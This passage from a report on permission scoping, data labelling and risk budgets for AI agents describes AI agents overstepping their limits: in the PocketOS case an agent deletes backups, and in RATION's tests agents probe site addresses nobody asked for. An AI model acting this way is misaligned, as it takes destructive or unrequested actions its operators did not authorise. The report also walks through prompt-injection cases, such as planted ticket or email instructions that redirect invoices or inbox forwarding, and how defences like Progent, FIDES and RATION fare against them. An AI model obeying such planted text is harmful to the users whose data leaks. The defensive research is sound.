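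In the example, adding the three tools needs approval, but restricting Slack messages to the user's own account after the agent has looked up the account's name does not. If a later email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger and the policy model proposes allowing it, the solver detects a new permission and holds it for approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may loosen Progent's policy during such a revision. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but whoever approves the change can still make a mistake. Sharma and colleagues class Progent with systems whose policies are the same for every task, but that is true only of the optional general rules an organisation can add on top.

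With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%, even when every proposed expansion was approved. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

These tests measure only the result, so a policy that allowed twenty unnecessary calls would score perfectly if none of the benchmark's attacks used them. Shi and colleagues also excluded two attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within what the task needs.

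A system could also skip the written policy and judge each call by whether it helps with the task, as Task Shield does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a test of relevance, separate from a grant of authority. In the support example, C-105's invoice might help explain an error on C-104's even if the employee has no authority to read it.

### How often the translation is right

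In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested the translation of task descriptions into permissions on its own. Noyan used 600 task descriptions for an invented company, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples.

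| | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied at least one needed permission | 21% | 11% |

A stricter threshold for granting permissions left fewer unneeded ones but blocked more legitimate work. Noyan had decided in advance that deployment required fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a needed permission and the average precision to be at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any of the six settings.

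The models still did far better than roles alone. Compared with granting all 15 permissions, role limits removed 27.9% of the total, weighted by risk, and adding the small model raised that to 84.4%. Part of that gain is spurious, because the figure also counts the removal of permissions that the tasks needed. Noyan's permissions are also coarse. For example, database_read doesn't specify whose records the agent may read, even when it is granted correctly. It also accounted for a quarter of the small model's unneeded grants at the model's recommended setting. Choosing among 15 labels should be easier than writing exact limits on arguments, so the more ambitious systems that write such limits may make more errors. Haiku 4.5 is an older and fairly small model, and a current one might do better.

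*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) helps to separate translation errors from enforcement errors. It describes a gateway that turns a request into a short-lived certificate listing the permitted kinds of action, the resources and the limits on effects. If the request is to create an entry for yesterday with the amount 23.50, the gateway rejects a call with the amount 2350. The certificate can only reduce what the agent's fixed permissions already allow.

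When Zhu and Wang supplied reference certificates for their synthetic tasks, their combined measure of unsafe exposure fell from 1 to 0. In full runs with real models, no unsafe action was completed, but the gateway still accepted unsafe proposals at rates between 9% and 27%, all as drafts awaiting review. A stricter method eliminated those too, but it substantially reduced useful work. The gateway reliably enforced the certificates, but some were too broad, and Zhu and Wang conclude that certificate precision is the main remaining bottleneck.

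### Freezing the authority before the agent reads anything

One defense against hostile text is to set the agent's permissions from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, and then freeze them. The ticket's author can't influence a list that the application finished before opening the ticket. Conseca works this way, and Progent can. With revisions switched off, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. For "what is the status of C-104's open invoice?", freezing the permissions doesn't limit the agent's work, since the request already names everything the agent needs.

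Freezing the policy for the whole task gives up some safety. Progent's attack rate was 1.0% with policy revisions and 2.5% without them, even though the test approved every expansion. Only 6% of the revisions were expansions, and the rest left the policy unchanged or tightened it using facts learned during the task. The automatic setting with the lowest attack rate accepted every narrowing and refused every expansion. A sensible rule is therefore to let the agent's authority shrink during a task but not grow.

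Even narrowing a policy is safe only if the first policy was safe. Suppose the employee didn't specify an email address, so the first policy allows email to any address, and the ticket then supplies the attacker's. The solver would accept restricting the policy to that address because this narrows it, but the first policy should not have allowed email to arbitrary addresses.

In harder cases, the right answer appears only during the task. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Some needs are predictable even though the user never mentions them. For example, a coding agent has to download software packages, and the operator can approve the package registry in advance for every task, but a recipient is less predictable.

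Suppose the employee writes, "Send the open invoice to whoever handles payments at C-104." The ticket's author writes that a new bookkeeper has taken over and gives an address at an outside firm. This could be true, or it could be ordinary invoice fraud. A frozen policy that contains only the address on file would block the new address even if the ticket is genuine, while a policy revised to follow the ticket would allow it even if the ticket is fraudulent. A better model wouldn't solve this, because a genuine ticket and a fraudulent one can be identical word for word. The company needs to confirm the change using a source that the ticket's author can't edit.

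PAuth can use such a fact when a trustworthy service holds it. In one of its test tasks, the user asks the agent to refund the 10.00 that a friend has just sent. The request doesn't name the friend's account, so the slice requires the agent to repay whoever the bank's signed records show as the sender of an incoming payment of 10.00. The agent can't choose the recipient, even though the recipient is unknown at the start. However, the rule takes the first matching payment in the list, so a stranger who had also just sent 10.00 might receive the refund.

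The method stops working when the value comes from free text. If the user asks the agent to write to the third address in a contacts file, PAuth marks the recipient as something no value can match, so the email service has to ask the user. The agent can avoid that question by reading the file first and submitting a rewritten request with the address highlighted for the user to confirm. But an agent that has read a malicious file may highlight an attacker's address, and the protection then depends on the user noticing it.

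Some requests hand the user's authority to whoever wrote the instructions. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that Conseca can't predict what to allow for "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The user has authorised instructions that nobody has translated into a policy yet, and anyone who can place text in that email shares in the authority. Zhu and Wang would split such work into two stages, each with its own certificate. For "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the first certificate allows only reading and summarising, and the gateway issues a second one for deletion after the user has picked a record. The agent could handle the manager's email the same way, by reading it, listing the proposed actions, and getting authority for those that the user accepts.

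All of these repairs end with a person approving something, and there is little evidence on how well people do that. Progent's attack rate fell to 0% with manual approval, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address. An employee with forty open tickets may not be that careful. The 6% figure is more encouraging, because people are more likely to read approval questions when they see few of them, especially if each one gives the exact address or amount.

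Freezing also works only if the request contains no text from an attacker. Noyan warns that a model will grant too much access if the task description is poisoned. For that reason, Zhu and Wang keep attachments and retrieved text separate from the user's message. But if an employee pastes the whole ticket into the message and adds "please deal with this", the attacker's text becomes part of what the system treats as authoritative. The support application could prevent this by giving tickets a separate field and taking authority only from what the employee types outside it.

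## Classifying data and restricting where it may go

The task authority for C-104 lets the support agent read an invoice, but it doesn't limit what happens to the contents afterwards. The invoice may include a bank account number that the agent doesn't need to answer the employee's question. The agent could then copy that number into an email it has permission to send. To prevent this, the policy must take into account how sensitive each piece of data is.

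### Four levels and who assigns them

Many organisations sort their data into four levels, though the names vary. The support company's levels could be:

- 0, public: the price list, which anyone may see
- 1, internal: invoice numbers and payment status, which all staff may see
- 2, confidential: customers' names, addresses and amounts owed, whose release would harm a customer or the company
- 3, restricted: bank account numbers, whose release would do serious harm

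The person responsible for the data, such as the head of finance for invoices, should choose its classification level. Labeling millions of records by hand is impractical, so people usually label a whole table or column, and new records inherit that label. Databricks, a data platform, recommends central rules based on data tags, because the owner of a single table can't override or remove those rules.

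A label can also name people. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which registers each sensitive record with its owner, its category and everyone authorised to receive it. The owner can enter these details by hand, or software can infer them from existing access lists, in which case any mistakes in those lists carry over.

The agent shouldn't supply the label, for the same reason that it shouldn't supply the purpose. When it proposes read_invoice for C-104, the gateway looks up the labels in the company's data catalogue and sends them to OPA with the other facts. OPA could then apply a table like this one, which uses purposes from the company's purpose tree:

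| Purpose | Public: price list | Internal: invoice status | Confidential: name, address, amount | Restricted: bank account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice-Query | allow | allow | allow | mask fields |
| Monthly-Report | allow | allow | mask fields | deny |
| Debt-Collection | allow | allow | ask a person | ask a person |
| Marketing | allow | deny | deny | deny |

For an invoice query, the mask might leave the last four digits of the account number visible, enough to confirm which account the company has on file. The table can only narrow the task authority, so "allow" in the first row still covers only C-104's invoice.

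### Filtering rows and masking fields

One invoice contains data at several classification levels, so a policy that can only allow or deny read_invoice either exposes the bank account or leaves the employee without an answer. A row filter limits which records a tool returns, and a mask hides or replaces some of their fields.

OPA can produce both. For a row filter, it evaluates the rules without knowing what the rows contain and turns whatever remains undecided into a database condition, such as one that admits only C-104's rows. Open Policy Agent's *Tutorial* lists three possible answers. If the answer is a condition, the application should add it to the query. An empty condition allows every row, and an empty answer allows none. These last two are easy to confuse, and treating both as "no filter" would return the whole table to a caller who should get nothing. Filtering rules are also limited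 to the part of Rego that can be translated into database conditions, as Open Policy Agent's *Writing valid Data Filtering Policies* explains.

An example mask in Open Policy Agent's documentation replaces every support ticket's description with a placeholder unless the user is an administrator. For the support agent, that mask would remove both the ticket author's hostile instruction and the background the agent was looking for.

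Filters and masks also have to be connected to the program that runs the queries. Trino, one such program, uses one OPA address to check whether a query is allowed and another to find out which rows to return. According to Trino's *Open Policy Agent access control*, the row-filter address is optional, and Trino filters no rows if it isn't set. A company could therefore write correct filters but still return every row for an allowed query because it forgot to set that address.

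### When the label is known only after the read

Unlike columns, free text has unpredictable contents. A customer may type a bank account number into a ticket, and the gateway can't detect that from the agent's request to read the ticket. It can still hold the result before the model receives it, scan it for sensitive content and request a second decision from the policy engine. The engine can then pass the text on, mask the number, send the text to a person or withhold it.

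FlowSeal does part of this by running the read, comparing the result with its registered records and noting which ones appear. It would miss an account number that nobody had registered, so a company would also need a scanner that recognises account numbers by their format. Once the text has reached the model, the policy can only restrict what the agent does next.

### How two permitted calls make a leak

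Suppose the employee asks the agent to check C-104's invoice and to email a courier about a late delivery. The task authority contains read_invoice for C-104 and send_email to the courier's address, so the policy allows both calls. But the model has already read the invoice when it writes to the courier, and it may include C-104's unpaid balance, either because a ticket contained an instruction to do so or because the balance seemed like useful background. Neither check detects the leak, because the first covers only the read and the second covers only the recipient.

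Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose that the policy engine keep a small record for each task, including the highest level of data the agent has touched. This level can rise during the task but not fall. A call that sends data outside the company gets the score

score = highest level touched ÷ ceiling

where the ceiling is the top of the scale, here 3. Every other call scores 0. If the agent also looked up C-104's bank account, the task could run like this:

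| Call | Highest level so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read the price list | 0 | 0 |
| Read C-104's invoice, bank account masked | 2 | 0 |
| Email the courier | 2 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Read C-104's bank account | 3 | 0 |
| Email the courier again | 3 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |

The engine can allow a call, pause it for a person's approval, or block it and end the task. If the company pauses calls that score at least 0.5 and blocks those that score at least 0.9, the first email waits for approval and the engine blocks the second. An email sent to the courier before the agent opened the invoice would have scored 0, which is correct because it couldn't have contained anything from the invoice.

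The score ignores the recipient, so sending C-104 its own invoice also scores 0.67. It also depends on how the company numbered its levels, so 0.67 doesn't mean a 67% chance of a violation. Kaptein and colleagues intend such scores as probabilities but acknowledge that in current implementations they often serve as measures of severity, for lack of data to calibrate them.

That matters when several policies score the same call. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores by multiplying the probabilities that each policy is not violated and subtracting the product from 1. If a second policy gives the email 0.2, the total is 1 − (0.33 × 0.8), or about 0.73. Ten policies that each return only 0.1 give 0.65, enough to pause a call that no single policy would have paused. The formula also assumes that violations of the policies are independent, which is unlikely when several of them respond to the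 same invoice.

The record also has to follow the data between agents. If the billing agent reads the invoice and explains it to the support agent, the support agent's record may still show level 0. Kaptein and colleagues want at least the highest level to be returned with the answer. They consider the question of what else to return unsolved.

### ToolGuardian's rule and its test

Kaptein and colleagues' paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested a similar idea, written as yes-or-no rules in a logic language. In their main example, an agent queries a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a service for sharing code. Both tools are harmless alone, and the task permits both calls. The rule blocks the sequence when three conditions hold:

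1. An earlier call read sensitive data.
2. A later call made a network request that changed something on an outside service.
3. The policy contains no exception for this flow.

The rule depends on the order of the calls and doesn't check whether the update contains any database records. So it would also block an update that only marked a job as finished, unless somebody had written an exception.

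Ravindran and Deochake ran 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. The logic program judged all 20 correctly, as did an ordinary Python version and a language model that received the full rules. Without the rules about combinations, the Python version still judged all 12 single calls correctly but only four of the eight sequences, and all four errors let a harmful sequence through. The language model judged 15 of 20 correctly when it received the same facts about the tools without explicit rules.

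The drop from eight to four is good evidence that checks on single calls miss this kind of leak. The perfect scores are weaker evidence because Ravindran and Deochake designed the few scenarios and the rules together. They say the result shows that the programs match the specification, not that the rules cover what real agents do.

Enforcing a rule like this also requires knowing which tools send data out, and a tool's description may omit that. ToolGuardian examines tools before admitting them. In a test on 16 tools, half of them malicious, it classified 88% correctly using descriptions, system-call records and trial runs. Accuracy fell to 81% when it also analyzed source code, because it found powerful functions in some legitimate tools and rejected two of them.

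### Missing and wrong labels

If the gateway counts unlabelled data as level 0, a customer list that nobody has classified can leave with a score of 0. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the gateway would treat unlabelled data as restricted until somebody labels it, though the people whose work this blocks will have a reason to want a low label.

Published tests largely avoid this problem. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tests FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data and tracks the labels as the agent works. The benchmark used, AgentDojo, has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't do that, because it doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write.

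Two sources may also label the same file differently, for example when a catalogue lists it as internal but a scanner finds account numbers in it. *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks labels across several agents, keeps all the labels. This is safer, but it adds to the next problem.

### When every output inherits the highest label

A language model mixes everything it has read, and no one can reliably tell which parts shaped a given sentence. Cautious systems therefore label each output based on all its inputs. The output gets the highest level among them or, if the labels are lists of permitted readers, only the readers who appear on every list. For example, if support, finance and C-104 may read an invoice, but only support and finance may read a note about it, then a summary of both may go only to support and finance.

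After an agent reads one confidential invoice, every draft and summary it writes during the rest of a long session becomes confidential, including an email to the courier that contains nothing from the invoice. Researchers call this label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make agents unusable unless there are safe rules for lowering labels. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), tracking with FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 scenarios in which no data had passed from source to destination. The paper's own method, NeuroTaint, raised only one in the same scenarios, but it also raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios designed to test sources with overlapping topics, compared with nine for FIDES.

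One response is to divide the work among agents so that fewer of them touch sensitive data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated over 9,000 tasks without a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in an agent already marked as having seen it. Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents lowered that share in every layout. Passing messages through a coordinator raised it, because the coordinator picked up the label of everything it relayed. Using more agents also lowered it, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even an ideal layout, in which agents communicated directly and only when the task required it, left many such calls. They conclude that some way of lowering labels is necessary.

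### Keeping the data out of the model's sight

FIDES keeps the label from rising by hiding data from the model that plans the work. For an email to C-104 about its invoice, with the ticket as background, it could work like this:

1. The agent reads the ticket. The tool labels the customer number as trusted and the text as untrusted. FIDES stores the text in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name.
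2. The agent reads the invoice, and FIDES stores the confidential fields in the same way.
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to draft the message from the two variables. The draft goes into a new variable with the combined label.
4. The planning model calls send_email with C-104's address on file and the name of the draft variable.
5. Before the email leaves, the policy checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it or the choice of recipient, and that C-104 is allowed to read everything the draft drew on.

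The hostile ticket can still spoil the draft, because the second model reads it, but it can't add a recipient or start an export. The planning model may also open a variable, but then its own label rises and the policy restricts its later calls. A less restrictive option is to ask the second model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ticket mentions a refund. A one-bit answer can't contain an instruction or an account number, so the policy may let the planning model use it.

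CaMeL, a related design, is stricter. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes it as isolating control flow (the sequence of steps) from data flow (the values that pass between them). The planning model writes the steps as code, and what the tools return can't change the plan. This works well for a request like "Email C-104 its invoice", but not for "do whatever the ticket asks", because those steps depend on what the ticket says.

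Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions. With the policy switched on, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any. The designs differed in how much work they could still finish when there was no attack:

| Tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
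| Ordinary agent with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the performance lost to the policy, except in travel, where the policy blocked little and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less performance. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file. The test hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, so it is better evidence about prompt injection than about how much secrecy labels reduce performance.

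FIDES also doesn't stop leaks through the agent's choices. If the agent emails a customer only when the fraud team has flagged the account, receiving the email reveals the flag, even if the text doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding nearly every outward call after the agent reads confidential data.

### Reviewed declassification

Declassification means deliberately lowering a label so that particular data can leave. In the courier example, an employee could confirm that the draft contains only a delivery date, and the gateway would release that one email. The task's record would stay at level 2.

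*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an extension of FIDES in which users approve releases of confidential data one call at a time, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Approval can be broader for untrusted data. A user can declare a whole email trustworthy, so that ten jobs listed in it need one approval instead of ten. Prudentia also gives the planning model the policy so that the model can avoid opening variables needlessly. With o3-mini, Prudentia finished 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without requesting approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that requested approval before every consequential action. The test measured how often the agent requests approval, but it did not measure how well people respond, since it assumed that they would approve legitimate calls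 and stop hostile ones.

When an outgoing message needs a content check, FlowSeal gives a separate language model only the relevant protected records and the proposed message, and the model returns "safe" or "blocked". The model never receives the conversation, so a requester can't use it to persuade the model. If the model blocks the message, the agent can ask for the data owner's consent. *SafeFlow* gives models less authority. A model may point to evidence, but its explanation alone can't authorise a release.

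Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against requests disguised as ordinary work, such as a shared page with a blank section for the agent to fill in. One defence that relied on instructions to the model leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items this way, while FlowSeal leaked 0.5%. FlowSeal's leak rate was at most 3.3% across all the attacks. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best competitor's 75.9%. None of those tasks asked for sensitive information, so the result doesn't show how often FlowSeal would block a release that the owner wanted.

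### Harmless records that become sensitive together

The finance director's travel dates and the name of the person who approves payments in the director's absence may each be classified as internal. A fraudster who has both knows whom to deceive and when, but the highest-level rule gives the pair level 1 because neither record is above it. Combining many records can also make them more sensitive. One invoice is confidential, but a quarter's invoices reveal the company's revenue before it publishes its results. The rule gives an outward call the same 0.67 after one invoice as after 5,000.

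Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on such aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. A company can forbid the combinations it foresees. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a bank separates its advisers from its traders, and once an agent has accessed data on one side, the policy blocks it from data on the other. A cap on the number of records per task would catch the 5,000 invoices but not the travel dates and the name.

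Combining records can also make them less sensitive. A total over 5,000 invoices reveals almost nothing about C-104, but it inherits the invoices' confidential label, so the finance team's monthly report could never leave the company. A standing declassification rule could allow the release of totals that cover at least 50 customers, for example. Even then, someone who obtained two totals that differed only in whether they included C-104 could subtract them and learn what C-104 owes.

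## Scoring risk and limiting a whole task

The courier email's score depends only on the most sensitive data the agent has touched. A company can base the score on other facts too, such as whether anyone can undo the action. It can also limit the total an agent does over a whole task. Both ideas came from research on military secrets.

### From secret documents to risk budgets

In 2004 JASON, a scientific panel that advises the US government, reviewed how the military classifies information. It found the rules so slow and rigid that troops often bypassed them (Washington Times, 2004). For example, the military treated images from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised practices. A team does much the same when it gives its agent a broad token because narrow ones keep blocking it.

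JASON wanted the government to decide how much risk it could accept and then share information up to that level. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes the panel's suggestion that the country can tolerate losing some number of secret documents each year. The number has to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. The panel also assigned risk to each access, whereas the existing system was based only on the document. For example, showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy.

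Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, point out that JASON gave no method for calculating such risks. They start from a simple definition:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

An organisation can use its existing classification levels to estimate the damage, but the probability is harder to estimate. Cheng and colleagues propose ranking accesses by how likely misuse seems and assigning higher probabilities to higher ranks. They admit that these are guesses, but argue that every access rule is a guess about the future. That is true, though a manager can dispute a yes-or-no rule more easily than a probability of 0.03.

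Their system allows an access if its risk score is below a soft boundary and denies it if the score is above a hard boundary. In between, it can allow the access with a precaution, such as closer auditing, and deduct the excess over the soft boundary from the user's risk budget. With boundaries of 0.4 and 0.8, an access that scores 0.62 uses 0.22, so a budget of 1 allows four such accesses. The organisation can move the boundaries when its tolerance for risk changes. A company could lower them to restrict all its agents at once during a security incident.

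Cheng and colleagues wanted managers to reward employees who achieved a lot with little risk. A promised bonus won't make an agent careful, so an agent's risk budget works only as a cap. Each task should also have its own budget, because one hostile ticket could use up a shared budget for everyone the agent serves.

The budget also has a gap, because accesses below the soft boundary don't count against it. For example, 5,000 invoice reads that score 0.27 each would use none of it. Cheng and colleagues say that an organisation's total risk stays below the sum of its users' budgets, but that leaves out the risk from these accesses.

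Few organisations adopted such systems. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that older methods such as roles worked well enough for people, who act slowly and can expect consequences for misuse. Agents act at machine speed and nothing deters them, so a limit on the total is more useful.

### A score for one call

For the support agent, the gateway could collect facts about the data's sensitivity, the recipient, the number of records, the amount of money, and whether the agent has already read text from a stranger. It could also check whether anyone can undo the action and how often the agent has made such a call. As with purposes and labels, none of these facts should come from the model.

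Suppose the company uses four of these facts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 0.4 × sensitivity + 0.3 × recipient + 0.2 × irreversibility + 0.1 × unusualness

Sensitivity is the level of the data the call reads or sends, divided by 3. Recipient is 0 inside the company, 0.5 for a known customer and 1 for a stranger. Irreversibility is 1 if nobody can undo the action, and unusualness is 1 if the agent has never made such a call. The company allows calls that score below 0.4, asks a person about those from 0.4 up to 0.8, and denies the rest.

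| Call | Sensitivity | Recipient | Irreversibility | Unusualness | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read C-104's invoice | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | allow |
| Email C-104 its invoice | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | ask a person |
| Email the invoice to a stranger | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | deny |
| Delete the invoice backups | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | allow |

The first three decisions are reasonable, but the last is dangerous. Deleting the backups neither reads nor sends any data, so it scores zero on two factors, and those zeros outweigh the highest possible scores on the other two. The company would interrupt an employee about an ordinary email but let the agent delete the backups without asking. PocketOS lost its backups to this kind of call.

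Different weights wouldn't solve the problem. The four weights add up to 1, and a factor at its maximum contributes only its own weight. Irreversibility would need a weight of at least 0.8 to cause a denial by itself. Emails can't be recalled, so every email would then score at least 0.8 and be denied. Using the highest factor instead of the weighted sum would also deny every email.

Some rules therefore have to apply whatever the score. The company can forbid the agent from deleting backups, calling a tool outside the task authority or sending restricted data to a stranger. OPA can check these rules first and calculate a score only for calls that pass. A low score then can't permit a forbidden call, and the score mostly determines whether to involve a person.

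The risk score at which the system should ask for approval depends on how many requests people will read carefully. The company can calculate scores for a few weeks without enforcing them, count how many calls would have needed approval, and then adjust the threshold. This controls the number of interruptions, but it doesn't show that the weights are right. With only three or four factors, a written table of cases may be easier to review than a formula.

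### How RATION limits a whole task

RATION, which Du and colleagues built at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, tracks several quantities separately and compares each with its own limit. It doesn't combine them into one score, so a low value on one can't hide a high value on another. In their example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

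RATION prepares the limits before the agent starts and then checks every call:

1. A language model reads the user's request and selects a category of similar past tasks, such as "invoice queries". Each category has a list of tools that the agent used in past runs, along with thresholds for normal activity.
2. The model also extracts explicit limits from the request. It can fix a value ("only to C-104's address"), cap a single call ("at most $200 per transfer") or cap the total ("at most three emails").
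3. Ordinary software checks each proposed call. If the call breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list, the software blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke.
4. If the call would push the run past a threshold for normal activity, the software holds it and asks the agent to reread the request. The agent may drop the call or propose it again. The threshold then rises to 1.5 times its previous value.

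RATION sets thresholds for three quantities: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs. For example, if RATION has 40 past invoice queries, it sorts them by number of calls and takes the 38th value. If that value is 8, RATION holds the ninth call of a new run. The threshold rises to 12 after this pause and to 18 after the next.

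About one harmless run in twenty will go over a threshold set this way, so blocking outright would stop a fair amount of legitimate work. Pausing is less disruptive, but it is a weak restraint because the model that decides whether the call is necessary has already read the hostile ticket. If it approves the call every time, an agent that starts with a threshold of 8 calls can make 5,000 after 16 pauses on that threshold. For systems with a user present, Du and colleagues expect the user to decide whether the call is necessary. The explicit limits, unlike the thresholds, don't rise, so an agent limited to "at most three emails" still can't send a fourth.

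RATION extracts only the limits that the user stated. If the user asks the agent to email someone without saying whom, nothing restricts the recipient. If the model twice returns limits in an invalid form, RATION runs the task without explicit limits. A company that adopts the design should probably follow the principle of fail-safe defaults and have RATION refuse the task or ask the user to rephrase it.

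### RATION against 13 other defences

Du and colleagues tested RATION on AgentDojo and ASB, which Progent's developers had also used, and on two newer benchmarks, DTap and AgentDyn. DTap covers 14 fields of work, from customer service to coding, and an automated attacker wrote its planted instructions. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must plan based on what it finds as it works.

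The 13 competitors take five approaches. Sandwich, Instructional and Spotlighting change the wording of the agent's input. PI Detector, Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel look for planted instructions. MELON and AttriGuard rerun steps to see whether a call depends on untrusted text. CaMeL and Twin Agent keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that acts. Tool Filter, Progent and DRIFT restrict tools or their arguments.

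The table gives results for six of the competitors. In each cell, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack.

| Defence | DTap | AgentDyn | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 65.7% | 53.7% / 55.1% | 62.5% / 58.2% | 46.8% / 47.5% |
| Spotlighting | 31.3% / 63.5% | 47.4% / 56.9% | 53.7% / 64.1% | 40.3% / 25.8% |
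| AttriGuard | 26.6% / 58.0% | 1.7% / 35.9% | 2.5% / 70.2% | 36.7% / 46.5% |
| CaMeL | 28.4% / 58.3% | 0.2% / 1.1% | 0.2% / 42.8% | 19.0% / 44.5% |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% / 27.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.4% / 23.8% | 9.5% / 47.5% |
| Progent | 31.1% / 63.4% | 2.2% / 4.1% | 7.1% / 64.3% | 0.7% / 48.0% |
| DRIFT | 29.2% / 58.5% | 5.4% / 30.1% | 9.2% / 68.1% | 9.5% / 49.5% |
| RATION | 16.5% / 69.1% | 1.4% / 57.3% | 0.0% / 76.9% | 0.0% / 59.0% |

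No competitor both allowed fewer successful attacks and let the agent complete more work than RATION on any benchmark. Tool Filter stopped more attacks than RATION on DTap, but the agent finished only 27.3% of its tasks. On AgentDyn, CaMeL and Progent stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed almost no work. Progent had done well on AgentDojo, where requests tend to name what the agent needs, so its low task completion on AgentDyn confirms how hard it is to set permissions in advance when the task unfolds as the agent works.

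When not under attack, the agent completed 80.4% of DTap tasks with RATION and 80.7% without it. The largest drop was on AgentDyn, from 68.3% to 63.3%, but the margin of error there is about 12 points either way.

The AgentDyn and AgentDojo figures come from GPT-4.1, an old model, so they need some caution. Du and colleagues chose it because GPT-5.4, which they used on DTap, resisted nearly all the attacks in both benchmarks with no defence. DTap is the more informative test, and about one attack in six still succeeded there. RATION also helped four other models on DTap, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3. Attack success rose in only five of the 70 combinations of model and field, each time by less than two points.

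Results on DTap varied a lot by field. With GPT-5.4, attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service, the field closest to the support agent, but only from 69.7% to 35.3% in coding. A coding agent's most used tool is often a command line, and Du and colleagues warn that a tool which accepts any command gives the software little to check. This probably explains much of the difference.

### Which limits did the work

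Du and colleagues also switched on RATION's controls one at a time, on AgentDyn and on DTap's telecom tasks:

| Controls switched on | Attack success, AgentDyn | Attack success, DTap telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Explicit limits on single calls | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus explicit limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus the list of tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

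Most of RATION's protection came from limits taken from the user's own words. The thresholds from past runs are its most original part, but they added nothing to security on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they prevented some further attacks, but task completion under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. Setting the thresholds at the highest value seen instead of the 95th percentile gave almost the same attack rates. A company that wants to start small could therefore begin with explicit limits and a list of tools, and add thresholds later.

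The thresholds may be more useful when nobody is attacking. Du and colleagues ran 12 web tasks in which the page the user named was missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 10 of them, mostly by probing other addresses on the site that nobody had asked it to visit. DRIFT, the best competitor tested, reduced this to 3, and RATION reduced it to 0. In 18 runs where a site refused requests because there were too many, the number of unsafe runs fell from 2 to 0. These tests are small, but the PocketOS agent went wrong in much the same way. Each attempt may look sensible on its own, so the problem shows only in the growing total.

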